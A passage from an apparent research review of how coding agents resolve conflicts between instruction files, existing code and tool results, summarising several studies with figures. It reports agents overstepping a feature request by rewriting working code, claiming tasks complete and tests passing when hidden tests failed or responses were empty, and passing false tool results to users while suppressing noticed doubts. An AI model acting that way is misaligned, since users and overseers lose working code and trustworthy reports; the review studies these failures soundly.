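Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects, each with three to eight modules, a passing test suite, an instruction file and a request for a new feature. The existing code consistently followed one set of conventions, and the instruction file specified another. Each feature required four or five choices between the two sets, drawn from 16 kinds, such as how to report messages, store money or signal errors. For every kind, some projects reversed which convention was in the file and which was in the code, such as print and logging, so a model's own preferences couldn't determine the overall result.

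The agents were Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol. They built each feature twice under normal conditions and twice with an extra sentence in the user's personal instruction file, which applies to all of the user's projects, for a total of 320 runs. The sentence was an instruction to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" whenever documentation and code disagreed, and to list each inconsistency in the final reply. A script classified the choices, and another model, which didn't know the condition, judged whether each final reply named a conflict.

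Without the sentence, 649 of 720 choices (90.1%) followed the stale file and 4.2% followed the code. The rest matched neither.

| | Claude Code | Claude Code with the sentence | Codex CLI | Codex CLI with the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that followed the code | 7.5% | 94.4% | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Runs that reported a conflict | 79 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 2 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code | 0 | 0 | 20 of 80 | 0 |
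| Runs that passed the tests | 100% | 100% | 78.8% | 100% |

Claude Code usually noticed the conflict and followed the file anyway. In the 79 runs where it reported a conflict, 86.2% of its choices still matched the file. One reply listed four modules that used logging and other conventions "which go against CLAUDE.md", so it treated the code as what needed correcting. This is close to what OpenAI recommends for unclear cases, because the agent guessed and told the user about the disagreement.

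Codex CLI said nothing about the conflict in 60 of its 80 runs, and in the other 20 it changed the existing code to match AGENTS.md. Those 20 runs removed a median of 198 lines from nine files. When the researchers restored the projects' original tests, the tests failed in 17 of the 20. In one project, kanbanlite, the code defined Column as an enumeration (a fixed set of named values), but AGENTS.md specified string constants. Although the user had asked only for a feature, Codex replaced the enumeration with strings, and the original tests could no longer import Column.

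The extra sentence raised the share of choices that followed the code from 4.2% to 91.4%. It also ended the rewrites, and every run then passed its tests.

### What a stale line costs

*The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026) had earlier reported the same preference for written rules. The researchers gave agents a style document with ten rules and a codebase that broke either four or all ten of them. The agents then wrote a series of small functions, receiving each task only after finishing the previous one. In all 39 trials, they followed the document on every decision where it conflicted with the code.

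The agents followed the document even when it required worse practices than the existing code showed. The researchers reversed some of the trials in this way to check whether the agents were just writing sensible code that happened to agree with the document. In the reversed trials, the agents did money calculations in floating-point numbers, which can introduce rounding errors, even though the existing code used whole cents.

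In a further test of 30 trials and 3,385 decisions, agents chose the better form 100% of the time with a good document, 0% with a bad one and 33% with none. Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that deleting an outdated convention file is better than leaving it in place. That is sound advice for a file as bad as theirs, but a real file may have one outdated line among many useful ones, and deleting the whole file would then do more harm than good.

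A stale line that names a command or a folder has different effects, because the agent discovers the error when it tries to use the line. Mehtiyev and colleagues studied three real stale lines: the pyflow test command described earlier, the location of a file in a machine-learning tool, and a procedure for adding a component to a Rust project. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 fixed bugs with each line left stale, corrected or removed, for a total of 732 runs. The table shows how many runs used the old path.

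| Line | Stale | Corrected | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test command | 78 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| Procedure | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| File location | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

The agents used a stale line when it came up in their task. Every fix to pyflow ended with running tests, so nearly every run used the old command. None of the tasks in the machine-learning tool required the file named in the stale line, and no agent looked for it.

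The agents fixed the bug in nearly every run whatever the state of the line, so measuring only success would have revealed no harm. Sonnet averaged 7.8 tool calls with the stale test command and 5.8 with the corrected one. This was the only difference in effort that the researchers could detect, and it was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. Two extra calls is a small increase, but the agent may make them in every session until someone fixes the line.

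Removing the test command didn't save Sonnet any work. It again needed 7.8 calls because it had to find out how to run the tests. In the Rust project, agents without the stale line sometimes guessed the same wrong folder from the structure of the code. An agent can still follow the code after a bad convention is deleted, but deleting a bad command also removes the only hint of the right one. Correcting the line is better when someone knows the right answer.

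Agents rarely gave maintainers a reason to make that correction. Of the 133 runs that used an old path, 130 found the current location or ran the tests another way, but only 21 mentioned the problem in the final reply. No reply suggested correcting the line, and no run edited an instruction file. Sonnet named the missing test folder in 17 of 20 runs when the bug report identified the broken function, and in none of 20 when the report was vague. With the specific report, it usually encountered the bad command late, while checking its fix, whereas with the vague one it encountered the command at the start, while reproducing the bug. Perhaps by the end of the runs with the vague report, the problem no longer seemed worth reporting.

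### Does the ranking explain it?

Xu and Wu attribute agents' preference for the file to the instruction hierarchy. They argue that if rank decides the outcome, agents should follow the file even after noticing the conflict, and a new instruction favouring the code should reverse the result. Both predictions held. Claude Code's emphatic introduction to the file can't be the main cause, because Codex CLI adds no such text and followed the file even more often.

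Both predictions would also hold if agents were trying to do what the team wants. The projects, as Xu and Wu describe them, contain nothing that shows whether the file or the code is newer. A new employee who finds logging in every module but print in the style guide might reasonably conclude that the team intends to change the code. On this explanation, the extra sentence works because it gives the agent better information about the user's wishes. The model wouldn't need to have learned to rank user messages above tool returns.

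The experiment by Mohammadi and colleagues makes how the file is delivered seem less important. They put their rules in STYLE.md, a file that neither Claude Code nor Codex CLI loads by default, and the tasks told agents to reread it. The rules therefore probably arrived as a tool return, as the code did, but agents still followed them in every trial. The task may have passed its authority to the document, as OpenAI's rules allow. If so, agents followed the document because someone had told them to use it, which makes the explanation based on rank hard to distinguish from the one based on the team's wishes.

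Agents may also learn little from code examples. With no style document, agents adopted the better form in only 33% of their decisions, even though the existing code showed it every time. A written rule may have an advantage simply because it states the convention, which agents must otherwise infer from the code. Mohammadi and colleagues leave open whether authority, the form of the text or the reading order is responsible.

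Rank also doesn't explain why the result depended on the subject. Claude Code followed the file in fewer than half of its choices about money and about configuration, although the file had the same rank there as in the other 14 kinds of choice. The model may have considered the consequences as well as the source of the instruction, since a program that mixes dollars and cents produces wrong totals, while one that mixes print and logging is only untidy.

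The outcome varies even when the competing texts have the same rank. In the Rust project, the bug report and the instruction file both reached Sonnet as user messages. In the 20 runs where the report named the module that now held the function, Sonnet searched the stale folder 12 times.

Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, accidentally found a similar split between agents. Dhuri gave four coding agents a one-page rules file that told them to add idempotency keys, identifiers that stop a repeated request from taking effect twice. The file also told them to do exactly what the task asked, and the tasks didn't ask for such keys. Three agents followed the task, and their scores on hidden tests changed by less than 2.5 percentage points. Codex CLI added the keys, and its score fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. In 11 of 36 steps, it reported that the work was complete and all tests passed. The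 tests it had written did pass, but more than half of the hidden tests failed.

Dhuri wrote the hidden tests to favour the task, so some of that drop reflects one person's reading of an ambiguous file. The 11 steps also came from only four small projects. But Codex CLI followed the written rule more strictly than other agents both in this study and in Xu and Wu's, so the difference may come from how OpenAI trained or configured it.

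The extra sentence shows that a clear statement of precedence can reverse what agents do, but there is much less evidence that rank is why they followed the file before it was added. None of these experiments tested that directly by putting the same line in a user message in some runs and in a tool return in others, with nothing else changed.

### When the code is out of date

The sentence assumes that the file is stale, which was always true in Xu and Wu's experiment. During a migration, the file is right about what new code should look like and the existing code is out of date. For example, a team decides to replace print with logging, records the new rule in CLAUDE.md and starts converting its 50 modules. Until most of them are done, an agent given the sentence would follow the existing code and write more print calls, which someone would later have to convert.

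The experiment's own figures give a rough idea of when the sentence helps. Let s be the share of disagreements in which the file is the outdated side. If agents can't tell which side is outdated, the share of correct choices is about

without the sentence: 0.042s + 0.901(1 − s)

with the sentence: 0.914s + at most 0.086(1 − s)

The second term in the lower line is a maximum because the 8.6% of choices that didn't follow the code include some that matched neither side. The two lines are equal when s is about one half. If the file is outdated in 80% of disagreements, the sentence raises the share of correct choices from 21% to roughly 74%. If the file is outdated in only 20%, the sentence lowers that share from 73% to 25% or less.

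None of these studies measured s. The rates of stale files reported earlier don't provide it either, because they leave out cases where the file is right and the code is outdated. s probably varies a lot between projects, and within one project over time. When an old, unmaintained file conflicts with the code, the file is likely to be the outdated one, but most of the code may still contradict a rule the team introduced last week.

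It is also unrealistic to weight the errors equally. If an agent follows an old convention for progress messages, the result needs only a little tidying. But suppose the instruction file forbids building database queries by pasting in text from users, which can let an attacker run commands on the database, and the older code does that. An agent that follows the code would add another security hole. The sentence makes no exception for rules that the code should obey, although Xu and Wu draw that distinction themselves and recommend that developers train models to check only descriptions against the code.

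Halfway through a migration, an instruction to follow the existing code may not even settle which convention to use. If 25 modules use print and 25 use logging, an agent could pick either, and its choice may depend on which module it opens first. The experiment did not test this case, because every project in it used a single convention throughout its code.

The project's version history could help, since it records when each line last changed. The agent would have to check the history of the line itself, because the date of the whole file can mislead. The stale location in Mehtiyev and colleagues' study remained through 13 later edits to its file. Even if the code is newer than the rule, the rule may still be current, because the code may break it.

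A team in the middle of a migration might want only the second half of the sentence, which asks the agent to report each inconsistency. A person could then decide which side to correct. Xu and Wu tested only the two halves together, so their results don't show whether asking for a report would be enough to stop Codex CLI from rewriting working code.

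## Whether agents change course when their own results disagree

In Xu and Wu's experiment, agents read code that contradicted the instruction file and mostly followed the file. A result from an agent's own test might influence it more, but that result can change the outcome only if the agent runs the test, notices the result, revises its belief and acts differently. Researchers have found failures at each of these steps.

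### Do agents test what they read?

Gao and Chen (2026), in *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation*, analysed 557 sessions that developers had recorded while working with coding agents. They split the sessions into 94,813 events, such as editing a file or running a test. In 1,615 of these events an agent read or looked for documentation. Gao and Chen counted how often a test followed within three events, and compared this with the rate after all other events in the same sessions. The ratio of the two rates is called lift:

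lift = P(test soon after documentation) / P(test soon after any other event) = 0.005 / 0.022 ≈ 0.23

A lift of 1 would mean that tests are as common after reading as at other times. Here they were less than a quarter as common. A test followed that closely after about 8 of the 1,615 consultations, compared with about 36 at the usual rate. The lift for building the program was 0.15.

This correlation doesn't show that reading a document makes an agent less likely to test. Agents may read mostly when there is nothing to test yet. Gao and Chen adjusted for the stage of work, position in the session, session length and agent type, and the odds of a test were still only 0.39 times as high after reading. However, their method for identifying the stage is rough. The three-event window is also short for sessions that average 170 events, and about half of all documentation reads were immediately followed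 by another read or written reasoning, which used up part of the window.

The study also reveals little about manuals in particular. API references made up only 2% of the consultations, while instruction files and the agents' own notes made up 57%. An agent has no reason to test an instruction such as "use British spelling". If an agent checked a manual by opening the source code, Gao and Chen's measure would not count that as a test.

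*AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that agents skip useful checks, because it includes an experiment where checking clearly helps. It gave 15 open-weight models invented office, travel and programming tasks. In 12 tasks, the agent had to change something in a simulated system, for example by submitting a refund. In one condition, the first attempt returned an unclear status such as "pending". The refund had gone through in half of the runs, and the agent could find out whether it had by looking up the order.

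Agents received the unclear reply in 310 runs. In 235, the agent neither successfully looked up the relevant record nor successfully retried the operation. Agents completed 14 of 180 tasks when the operation had silently failed, compared with 67 of 180 when it had gone through. The low completion rates partly reflect the models' general weakness, since three of the 15 models completed none of the benchmark's ordinary tasks. But the two strongest models, which each completed 11 of these 12 tasks under normal conditions, completed only about half of their runs when the reply was unclear.

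### Results that agents collect but don't use

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight scientific domains, from simulating molecules to identifying the metals dissolved in an unknown solution. Their figures on ignored evidence are the most widely quoted. Agents left evidence unused in 68% of traces (a trace is the full record of one run), and contrary evidence led to a new hypothesis in only 26%. Both percentages come from a sample of about 620 traces, all from agents that wrote out their reasoning between tool calls.

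Claude Sonnet 4.5 coded the traces in two passes. It first labelled each step as, for example, a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence or a judgement, and every tool return automatically counted as evidence. It then drew arrows between the steps, such as from a measurement to the hypothesis it contradicted. The researchers searched the resulting diagrams for set patterns. Evidence that the agent collected but never used counted as "non-uptake", and Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* explains that a single instance put a trace in the 68%.

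The 68% is a poor measure of stubbornness because an agent that collects more evidence has more chances to leave some of it unused. The figures for each model show this problem.

| Model | Traces with unused evidence | Traces with a revision after contrary evidence | Traces with a contradiction left unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 41% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 77% | 21% | 24% |
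| GPT-OSS-120B | 35% | 13% | 8% |

Claude had the most unused evidence, revised its hypotheses most often, and made the most tool calls. Unused evidence was more common in routine workflows (82%) than in tasks that required testing hypotheses (60%), perhaps because workflows produce many tool outputs that need no further thought, such as a message that a file has been converted.

The 26% is a share of all traces, including those in which nothing contradicted the agent's hypothesis. Science News's statement that agents successfully used contradictory evidence "only 26 percent of the time" is therefore easy to misread. The last column of the table gives a better comparison, showing that Claude's traces contained a revision more often than an unresolved contradiction.

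The coding probably exaggerates how much evidence went unused, because Claude was instructed to leave out an arrow when it was unsure, and a missing arrow makes evidence look unused. Experts agreed with 95.7% of Claude's labels and arrows in 25 traces, but they appear to have judged only the arrows it drew. The paper's appendix also gives a second set of figures that conflict with the table, including revision rates of 4% for Claude and 1% for GPT-4o.

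An experiment in the same paper is more convincing. Ríos-García and colleagues took most of the steps from a failed run, placed them in a new agent's history and let the agent continue. They used tasks that agents normally solved 20% to 80% of the time. In the two domains that depended most on testing hypotheses, success fell to 12% or less. Agents rarely recovered from reasoning that had already gone wrong, although in the chemistry tasks the replayed steps may also have used up part of a limited sample. All three models date from 2024 or 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current agents.

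Agents can also overlook a result. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) studied agents that came across the solution to their task while exploring. The paper used a model to read the agents' next three turns and found that they had mostly ignored the solution rather than suspected a trap. In an example from Pysklo and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 had no documentation for Box's new requests and tried an older kind. It received empty responses but still reported that the task was complete.

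### Why decisive evidence can leave a diagnosis unchanged

The traces don't show why agents fail to use evidence, partly because nobody knows what an agent should ideally have concluded at each step. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by testing agents on artificial organisms, each with 20 invented genes and one hidden fault, such as a gene stuck at high activity. An agent could raise, lower or block genes and watch three measurable traits. It had to name the fault before trying to cure the organism. The researchers could simulate every possible fault and experiment, so they knew which results would separate the true fault from a rival explanation.

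Seven models each worked on 60 organisms. On the 43 where an available experiment could rule out a rival explanation, they ran 6,596 experiments before giving a diagnosis. Of these, 24.1% separated the true fault from a rival, slightly more than the 19.2% expected from random choice. Agents still came across such evidence in 91% of sessions and usually ran many more experiments afterwards, but their accuracy in those sessions was only 0.30.

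In one session, the agent suspected gene G008 and tested it in three ways. Each result fitted the true fault better than a fault in G008. The agent ran another 14 experiments and then blamed G008 anyway. It still cured the organism, because changing a gene further down the chain can compensate for a fault elsewhere.

One such result doesn't always settle the diagnosis, since some organisms had several rival explanations that needed separate experiments. So Gogleva and colleagues gave all seven models the same experimental records, with varying amounts of help, to find out where the reasoning failed.

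| What the model received | Accuracy across the seven models |
|---|---|
| One result, two possible causes and what each predicts | 0.97–1.00 |
| The full record, two possible causes and what each predicts | 0.88–1.00 |
| The full record and two possible causes | 0.51–0.74 |
| The full record only | 0.37–0.77 |
| Its own live investigation | 0.09–0.58 |

Models could find the decisive result in a long record and draw the right conclusion from it if they already had each cause's predictions. Accuracy fell sharply when they had to work out the predictions themselves. In the third row, models chose between two causes and almost never answered that they couldn't tell, so the weakest did no better than guessing.

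When the researchers assigned seven models a hypothesis and showed them a result that contradicted it, along with the predictions, six models revised the hypothesis every time and the seventh did so in 94% of cases. The models did worse on 43 results that fitted both causes equally well. They recognized this only 30% to 53% of the time, and changed their hypothesis without good reason after 5 to 13 of these results.

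The payment problem should be one of the easier cases, because the agent needs only simple arithmetic to predict the receipt if the field takes dollars and the receipt if it takes cents. A manual on how a search engine ranks results is harder to test, because the agent may not be able to predict what the results would be if the manual were wrong.

Agents that diagnosed the fault correctly had usually pushed the faulty gene both up and down. Accuracy was 0.71 in sessions where agents pushed it in both directions and 0.04 where they pushed it in only one. Comparing the two effects may make the evidence easier to interpret, but agents that already suspected the right gene may also have tested it more thoroughly.

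### Stubborn or too easily moved?

Some researchers say agents ignore their own results because they fail to update their beliefs. Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, studied agents that do household tasks in a text simulation. In their main example, an agent sees a knife on a table and then decides that it still needs to find one.

The researchers collected 100 cases in which an agent had overlooked an observation like this. They stopped the agent at three points and added a yes-or-no question to its history, such as whether an object was in a box. They measured its belief as its preference for "yes" over "no", minus the same preference when it saw the question without any history. Before acting, the agents leaned neither way. After acting, but before seeing the result, they had a strong but wrong expectation. Seeing the result weakened that expectation only slightly,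 which the researchers call belief inertia.

Adding a correct description of the situation fixed the belief and raised the success rate, so the agents could finish the task once they had the facts right. But the researchers chose these 100 cases because the agent had overlooked something, so the cases don't show how common inertia is. The agents were also small models trained for such tasks.

Wang and colleagues then had agents write down what they expected from an action, compare it with the result and update a written summary of the situation. This raised success by about 10 percentage points on average in the trained models. For DeepSeek V3.2, a much larger model that already reasoned before each action, the gain on the household tasks was only 0.7 to 2.4 points. According to the paper's formulas, the model already has the result when it writes its expectation, so the result may influence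 the expectation.

Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, found the opposite tendency in larger models. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, searched up to 159,000 options for the best protein, catalyst or chemical recipe. In each of ten rounds, they chose a batch of experiments and received the measured results. Another model read their reasoning and estimated how likely they thought each ingredient was to be in the best recipe.

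The researchers judged these beliefs with a rule that holds for any Bayesian agent. Its belief after the next result should, on average, equal its belief now:

E[next belief | current belief] = current belief

The payment agent with 0.95 trust in its manual obeys this rule. It has a 6.4% chance of a contrary receipt, which would lower its trust to 0.297, and a 93.6% chance of a confirming one, which would raise it to 0.995. Its expected trust after the test is therefore still 0.95. If the agent overreacted to the contrary receipt and dropped to 0.05, its expected trust would be 0.934, so it could predict before the test that its trust would fall on average. An agent that lowered its trust too little after a contrary receipt would break the rule in the other direction, with expected trust above 0.95.

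All five models overreacted to the results. Their high beliefs tended to fall and their low ones to rise, and their beliefs moved further than the drop in their uncertainty justified. The first batch of results moved their beliefs about three times as much as later batches did. This held whether the prompt gave the real chemical names, replaced them with generic labels or disguised the problem as a choice among cars and trees. Akke and colleagues conclude that the models were not entrenched in what they already knew.

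That conclusion is well supported for the setting studied, but it doesn't show that models readily give up a specific claim. Most of the beliefs were vague expectations about many possible ingredients. The models could also keep a belief by never testing it. In one reaction, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 consistently avoided the best ligand (a molecule that binds to the catalyst's metal), so they missed results that might have changed their beliefs.

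Overreacting to one result can even make an agent stop looking for others. In *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), an agent running Claude Opus 5 played a game about combining gems. After one failed combination, it wrote the rule "never combine tier-3 gems", treated its list of recipes as complete and kept repeating the same plan. In a different game, it noticed that its room assignments had left no safe place for the last guest and changed its approach. These are single examples and may not be typical.

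Agents correct many of their mistakes when they can keep experimenting. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) studied people and models playing puzzle games whose rules they had to discover. In their successful runs, the models drew 593 wrong conclusions about the rules and later corrected 451 (76%). The people corrected 11 of 15. The models' figures exclude unsuccessful runs, some of which may have failed because the model never corrected a mistake.

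### From a contrary result to a different action

An agent may notice an error and still not fix it. *Experience Rot* (2026) tested agents on a service that had changed since they learned to use it. Giving them a version number and a notice of the update raised their success rate only to 50%. Telling them to read back what the service had stored and correct any mismatch raised it to 91%. The agents still tried the old method first, but then saw the wrong entry and fixed it. This took 6.5 model calls per task, compared with 2.9 when their experience was still valid.

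The read-back also helped when the documentation didn't explain the change. Telling agents to consult the documentation made all of them search it, but the answer wasn't there, so only 25% succeeded. With the read-back, 69% succeeded. The agents could learn the new behaviour from their own results, although they needed an average of 10.6 calls.

Across both versions, 77 runs still failed. In 59 of them, the service returned an entry that showed the wrong state and the agent didn't try again. It's unclear from the counts whether these agents missed the error or saw it and stopped. In the previous section's example, Claude Code clearly noticed the conflict, because it reported that the code contradicted the instruction file, but it followed the file anyway.

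Agents often fail to reach the right result even when they are told about a correction. In another condition of *AGIBenchmark*, Zhu and colleagues gave the agent one outdated piece of information at the start of each task, such as an old expense limit or return policy. When the agent first used it, a notice explained what had changed and where to find the current version. The final task was the same as in the ordinary condition, where the agent had the right information from the start.

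The models succeeded 129 times and failed 231 times in the ordinary condition. When they received a correction, 52 of those successes became failures and 20 of the failures became successes. Some of these changes must be due to chance, because each model attempted each task only once per condition, but total successes still fell to 97. On the three software tasks, seven results improved and one got worse. The correction in those tasks came after the agent had begun to write code, so having to revise work already under way doesn't explain the losses on the other tasks.

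This experiment is easier for the agent than the payment problem in one respect, because the notice identifies both the error and the source to believe.

### When the belief comes from a manual

Most of these studies don't involve a document that could be wrong. Ríos-García, Gogleva, Wang, Akke and their colleagues studied conflicts between an agent's results and its own hypothesis, expectation or background knowledge. Gao and Chen observed agents reading real documents but didn't know whether the documents were correct. *AGIBenchmark* replaces one official statement with a newer one. An agent might give up its own guess more easily than a claim in a manual, given how much an official label sways models in other experiments.

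*MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) comes closer to testing this. Its researchers noticed that people who report software bugs often include their own theory of the cause, and that agents frequently follow this theory when it is wrong. So they built tasks around a reasonable but mistaken explanation that the agent could disprove through its own work on the code. However, the explanation comes from the user, so an agent may treat it as part of the instructions.

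Two experiments described earlier used documents that were definitely wrong. Agents that used the outdated lines in Mehtiyev and colleagues' instruction files nearly always worked around them, but the wrong filter names that Dip and colleagues planted in API documentation usually led to wrong answers. The models and tasks differed, but so did the feedback the agents received. A missing folder interrupts the work, while an API that ignores a misnamed filter returns a plausible number, so the agent sees no contrary result unless it runs a second query.

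*Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from earlier research on documents that disagree with their code. Agents can recover from such errors, but whether they do depends on the model's ability, the structure of the task and the feedback they receive.

None of this isolates the effect of the manual's authority. To measure that, researchers could give agents the same $1.00 receipt and vary only the source of the belief that amounts are in dollars, attributing it to the official manual in some runs and to the agent's own earlier guess in others. They would also need runs in which the manual is right and the sandbox is faulty, since otherwise an agent that believes every receipt would get a perfect score. The agent's next charge would show which source it had trusted.

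## When a tool returns a false result

The payment agent's sandbox receipt is a tool result, and it can be as wrong as the manual. Search engines return outdated pages, and an agent's own tests can contain bugs. Researchers study how agents handle such errors by making a tool return false content and checking whether that content appears in the agent's answer.

### How often agents pass on false results

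*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models with three tools: web search, a sub-agent and a code executor.

In the web search test, the agents answered 418 factual questions. Another model rewrote the search results to support a false answer and removed the correct one. For example, a search for Germany's chancellor pointed to Olaf Scholz, who had already left office. In the sub-agent test, a separate model summarized papers and novels for the agents. Each summary contained one false main claim, such as that the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, relies on convolution instead of attention. In the code executor test, the agents ran their own code to solve 300 arithmetic problems. The researchers multiplied or divided every number in the output by a fixed factor between 1.01 and 2, and in half of the problems they also reversed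 the sign.

The adoption rate is the share of runs in which the false content reached the agent's final answer. The override rate is the same share, counting only items that the model usually answers correctly without the tool. The table gives averages over the 14 models.

| Tool | Correct without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
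| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

All 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth when answering without search, but several changed their answer to Albert II, a monkey, after receiving the altered results.

Agents rejected many of the more obvious errors. When the search results gave the answer to an unrelated question, such as "11" for the chancellor's name, agents adopted it only 12.6% of the time. They adopted 56.3% of the false code outputs that kept the correct sign and 14.7% of those that reversed it. They also adopted false results far less often for addition (13.0%) than for logarithms (57.1%), which are harder to estimate.

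Yang and colleagues repeated the search test on four stronger models, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, using 90 of the questions. Adoption rates ranged from 48.9% to 59.3%, and override rates from 33.3% to 40.0%. Each model answered each question only once, so the margins of error are wide. For Sonnet 5, the 95% interval for the override rate runs from 14% to 55%.

Tool errors reduced accuracy more when a task needed two tools. Six models had to look up a literary fact and use it in a calculation. Their accuracy was over 98% when both tools worked and between 20% and 26% when both returned false results.

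### When following the tool is reasonable

A high override rate can be consistent with good judgement. When given true results, six of the models answered 94.2% of the search questions correctly, compared with about 53% from memory. A model that knows only this should usually accept the search result, even though it will sometimes give up a correct answer.

The study's highest rates come from a case where the agents had almost no alternative to relying on a sub-agent's report. Seven models answered four-option multiple-choice questions about long documents that only the sub-agent had read. They adopted the report's false answer in 94.7% of runs, with an override rate of 91.9%. Relying on the report was sensible, because they got 40.3% of the questions right without a report and 99.2% right with a true one.

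The code executor is a fairer test of judgement than the other two tools because the agents could have checked it. The researchers multiplied every number it returned by the same factor. Repeating a calculation would have given the same wrong answer, but a program that only printed 1 would have exposed the fault. If the factor was 1.3, the output would have been 1.3, and the agent could have divided its earlier result by 1.3 to correct it. The agents had no such test for the other tools, because every altered search contained the false answer and not the correct one, and asking the sub-agent again produced the same text.

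### Code output and the user's word

Six models also received the same false content as text in the user's message. They adopted false search results about as often from the user (77.4%) as from the tool (75.4%), and the same was true of false summaries (36.7% and 39.0%). But with code output, they adopted the false number in 40.2% of cases when it came from the executor and in only 1.8% when the user stated it.

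Part of this gap may be justified, because a model has access to the code it wrote but not to how a user arrived at a number. The instructions may explain another part. The executor prompt included an order to use the tool, while the no-tool prompt was to "solve the problem yourself". The researchers used the no-tool prompt when the user supplied search results. If they also used it when the user supplied an arithmetic result, the models had instructions to distrust the user's number, or at least to work without it. In any case, a model's resistance to false numbers in a chat poorly predicts how it will treat the output of its own code.

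### Doubts that don't reach the user

Agents often passed on a false result despite signs of doubt. Nearly every model called the executor more often when its output was false. Yang and colleagues examined the final reasoning of six models in the runs where the models adopted the error. Qwen3-30B adopted it in 355 runs with the code executor. It mentioned a conflict in 312 of them and wrote down the correct value in 259, but none of its final answers included a warning.

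Only the two Qwen models provide their full reasoning, while the GPT and Gemini models provide summaries. GPT-5.4 mini's summaries mentioned a conflict in just 4.1% of the runs that had one. Summaries may leave out doubts, so these figures don't show that the GPT models were less suspicious. The researchers also counted remarks about rounding or formatting as conflicts.

Across search and the code executor, 4.2% of the final answers that adopted false content included a warning to the user. Most of the warnings came from one model, Muse Glimmer, which included one in about half of the cases where it adopted a false search result. Excluding Muse Glimmer, the overall rate was 1.5%.

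Warnings would matter even if they didn't make the answers more accurate, because without a note that two calculations disagreed, a user who receives a wrong total has no reason to check it.

### Remedies and what they cost

Yang and colleagues tried three additional instructions on six models. COMPARE told the model to compare the tool's result with its prior knowledge before answering. VERIFY told it to run one substantively different check if the result conflicted with what it knew. DISCLOSE told it to present any unresolved conflict to the user. In the table, "correct" is accuracy when the tool returned true results, and "adopted" is the adoption rate when it returned false ones.

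| Tool and measure | No instruction | COMPARE | VERIFY | DISCLOSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search: adopted | 75.4% | 67.6% | 70.0% | 72.0% |
| Search: correct | 94.2% | 90.9% | 94.2% | 93.3% |
| Sub-agent: adopted | 39.0% | 29.3% | 35.2% | 38.0% |
| Sub-agent: correct | 68.1% | 63.7% | 69.9% | 66.4% |
| Code: adopted | 40.2% | 31.2% | 30.4% | 38.6% |
| Code: correct | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

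The COMPARE instruction isn't worth using for web search unless the results are very unreliable. It lowered accuracy by 3.3 points when the results were true. On questions where a model received the false answer both with and without the instruction, COMPARE lowered adoption of that answer by 5.3 points. If losing a correct answer is as bad as adopting a false one, COMPARE helps overall only when more than 3.3/(3.3 + 5.3), or about 38%, of searches return false results.

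Nearly all of that drop in accuracy came from Qwen3-30B, which fell from 90.7% to 71.5% with true results. No other model lost more than a point. In the test with false results, the planted answer appeared in only 204 of Qwen3-30B's 418 runs under COMPARE, compared with about 380 in each round without COMPARE. The model probably often skipped the search and answered from memory.

VERIFY had almost no downside on average, and it may work better in ordinary use than in this experiment, where a second search could only return the same false answer. But its effect varied a lot. It cut GPT-5.4 nano's adoption of false code output from 60.4% to 31.3%, but raised Qwen3-30B's adoption of false summaries from 42.2% to 49.1%. DISCLOSE barely changed adoption, but its main purpose was to get the model to report conflicts, which the table doesn't measure.

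Reliability labels helped less. The researchers marked each false search result as having high or low reliability and told the models to take the label into account. The models still adopted 70.3% of the results labeled low, compared with 74.9% of those labeled high. Without that instruction, the labels had no statistically significant effect. The experiment labeled only false results, so it doesn't show how much accuracy would fall if true results were mistakenly labeled low.

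Training did not reliably fix the problem either. Of the four methods tested on three open models, only preference training lowered adoption of false results in all three. It showed a model pairs of responses to a false result, with the better response rejecting it. This reduced adoption by 1 to 5 points but lowered accuracy with true results by up to 1.7 points. Training on examples of successful searches raised GPT-OSS-20B's adoption of false results by 12.1 points and lowered its accuracy with true results by 11.0. The experiments were small, with 327 pairs used for preference training, and Qwen3-30B generated the examples for all three models.

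The last remedy was to alter the model's internal state, much as Kumar and Chopra did to reduce source deference. Yang and colleagues first trained a probe, which almost perfectly distinguished true code output from false output that the model had accepted. The models' internal states therefore differed between the two cases, although the models treated both outputs the same way.

The researchers then added the average difference between the two states while the model was working. A small amount reduced Qwen3-30B's adoption from 58% to 45% and raised its accuracy with false output from 23% to 29%. In Gemma-4-31B, the same treatment lowered adoption by 3 points and accuracy by 10, so rejecting the tool's number more often did not make the model more accurate. A large amount lowered Qwen's adoption to 3%, but its accuracy with true output fell from 100% to 10%.

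### When no evidence is better than false evidence

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blindly Trust It*, asked whether an agent would do better with no information from a tool than with misleading information. They kept the prompt, the available actions and the number of steps the same, and varied only whether the tool calls returned true evidence, misleading evidence or no evidence.

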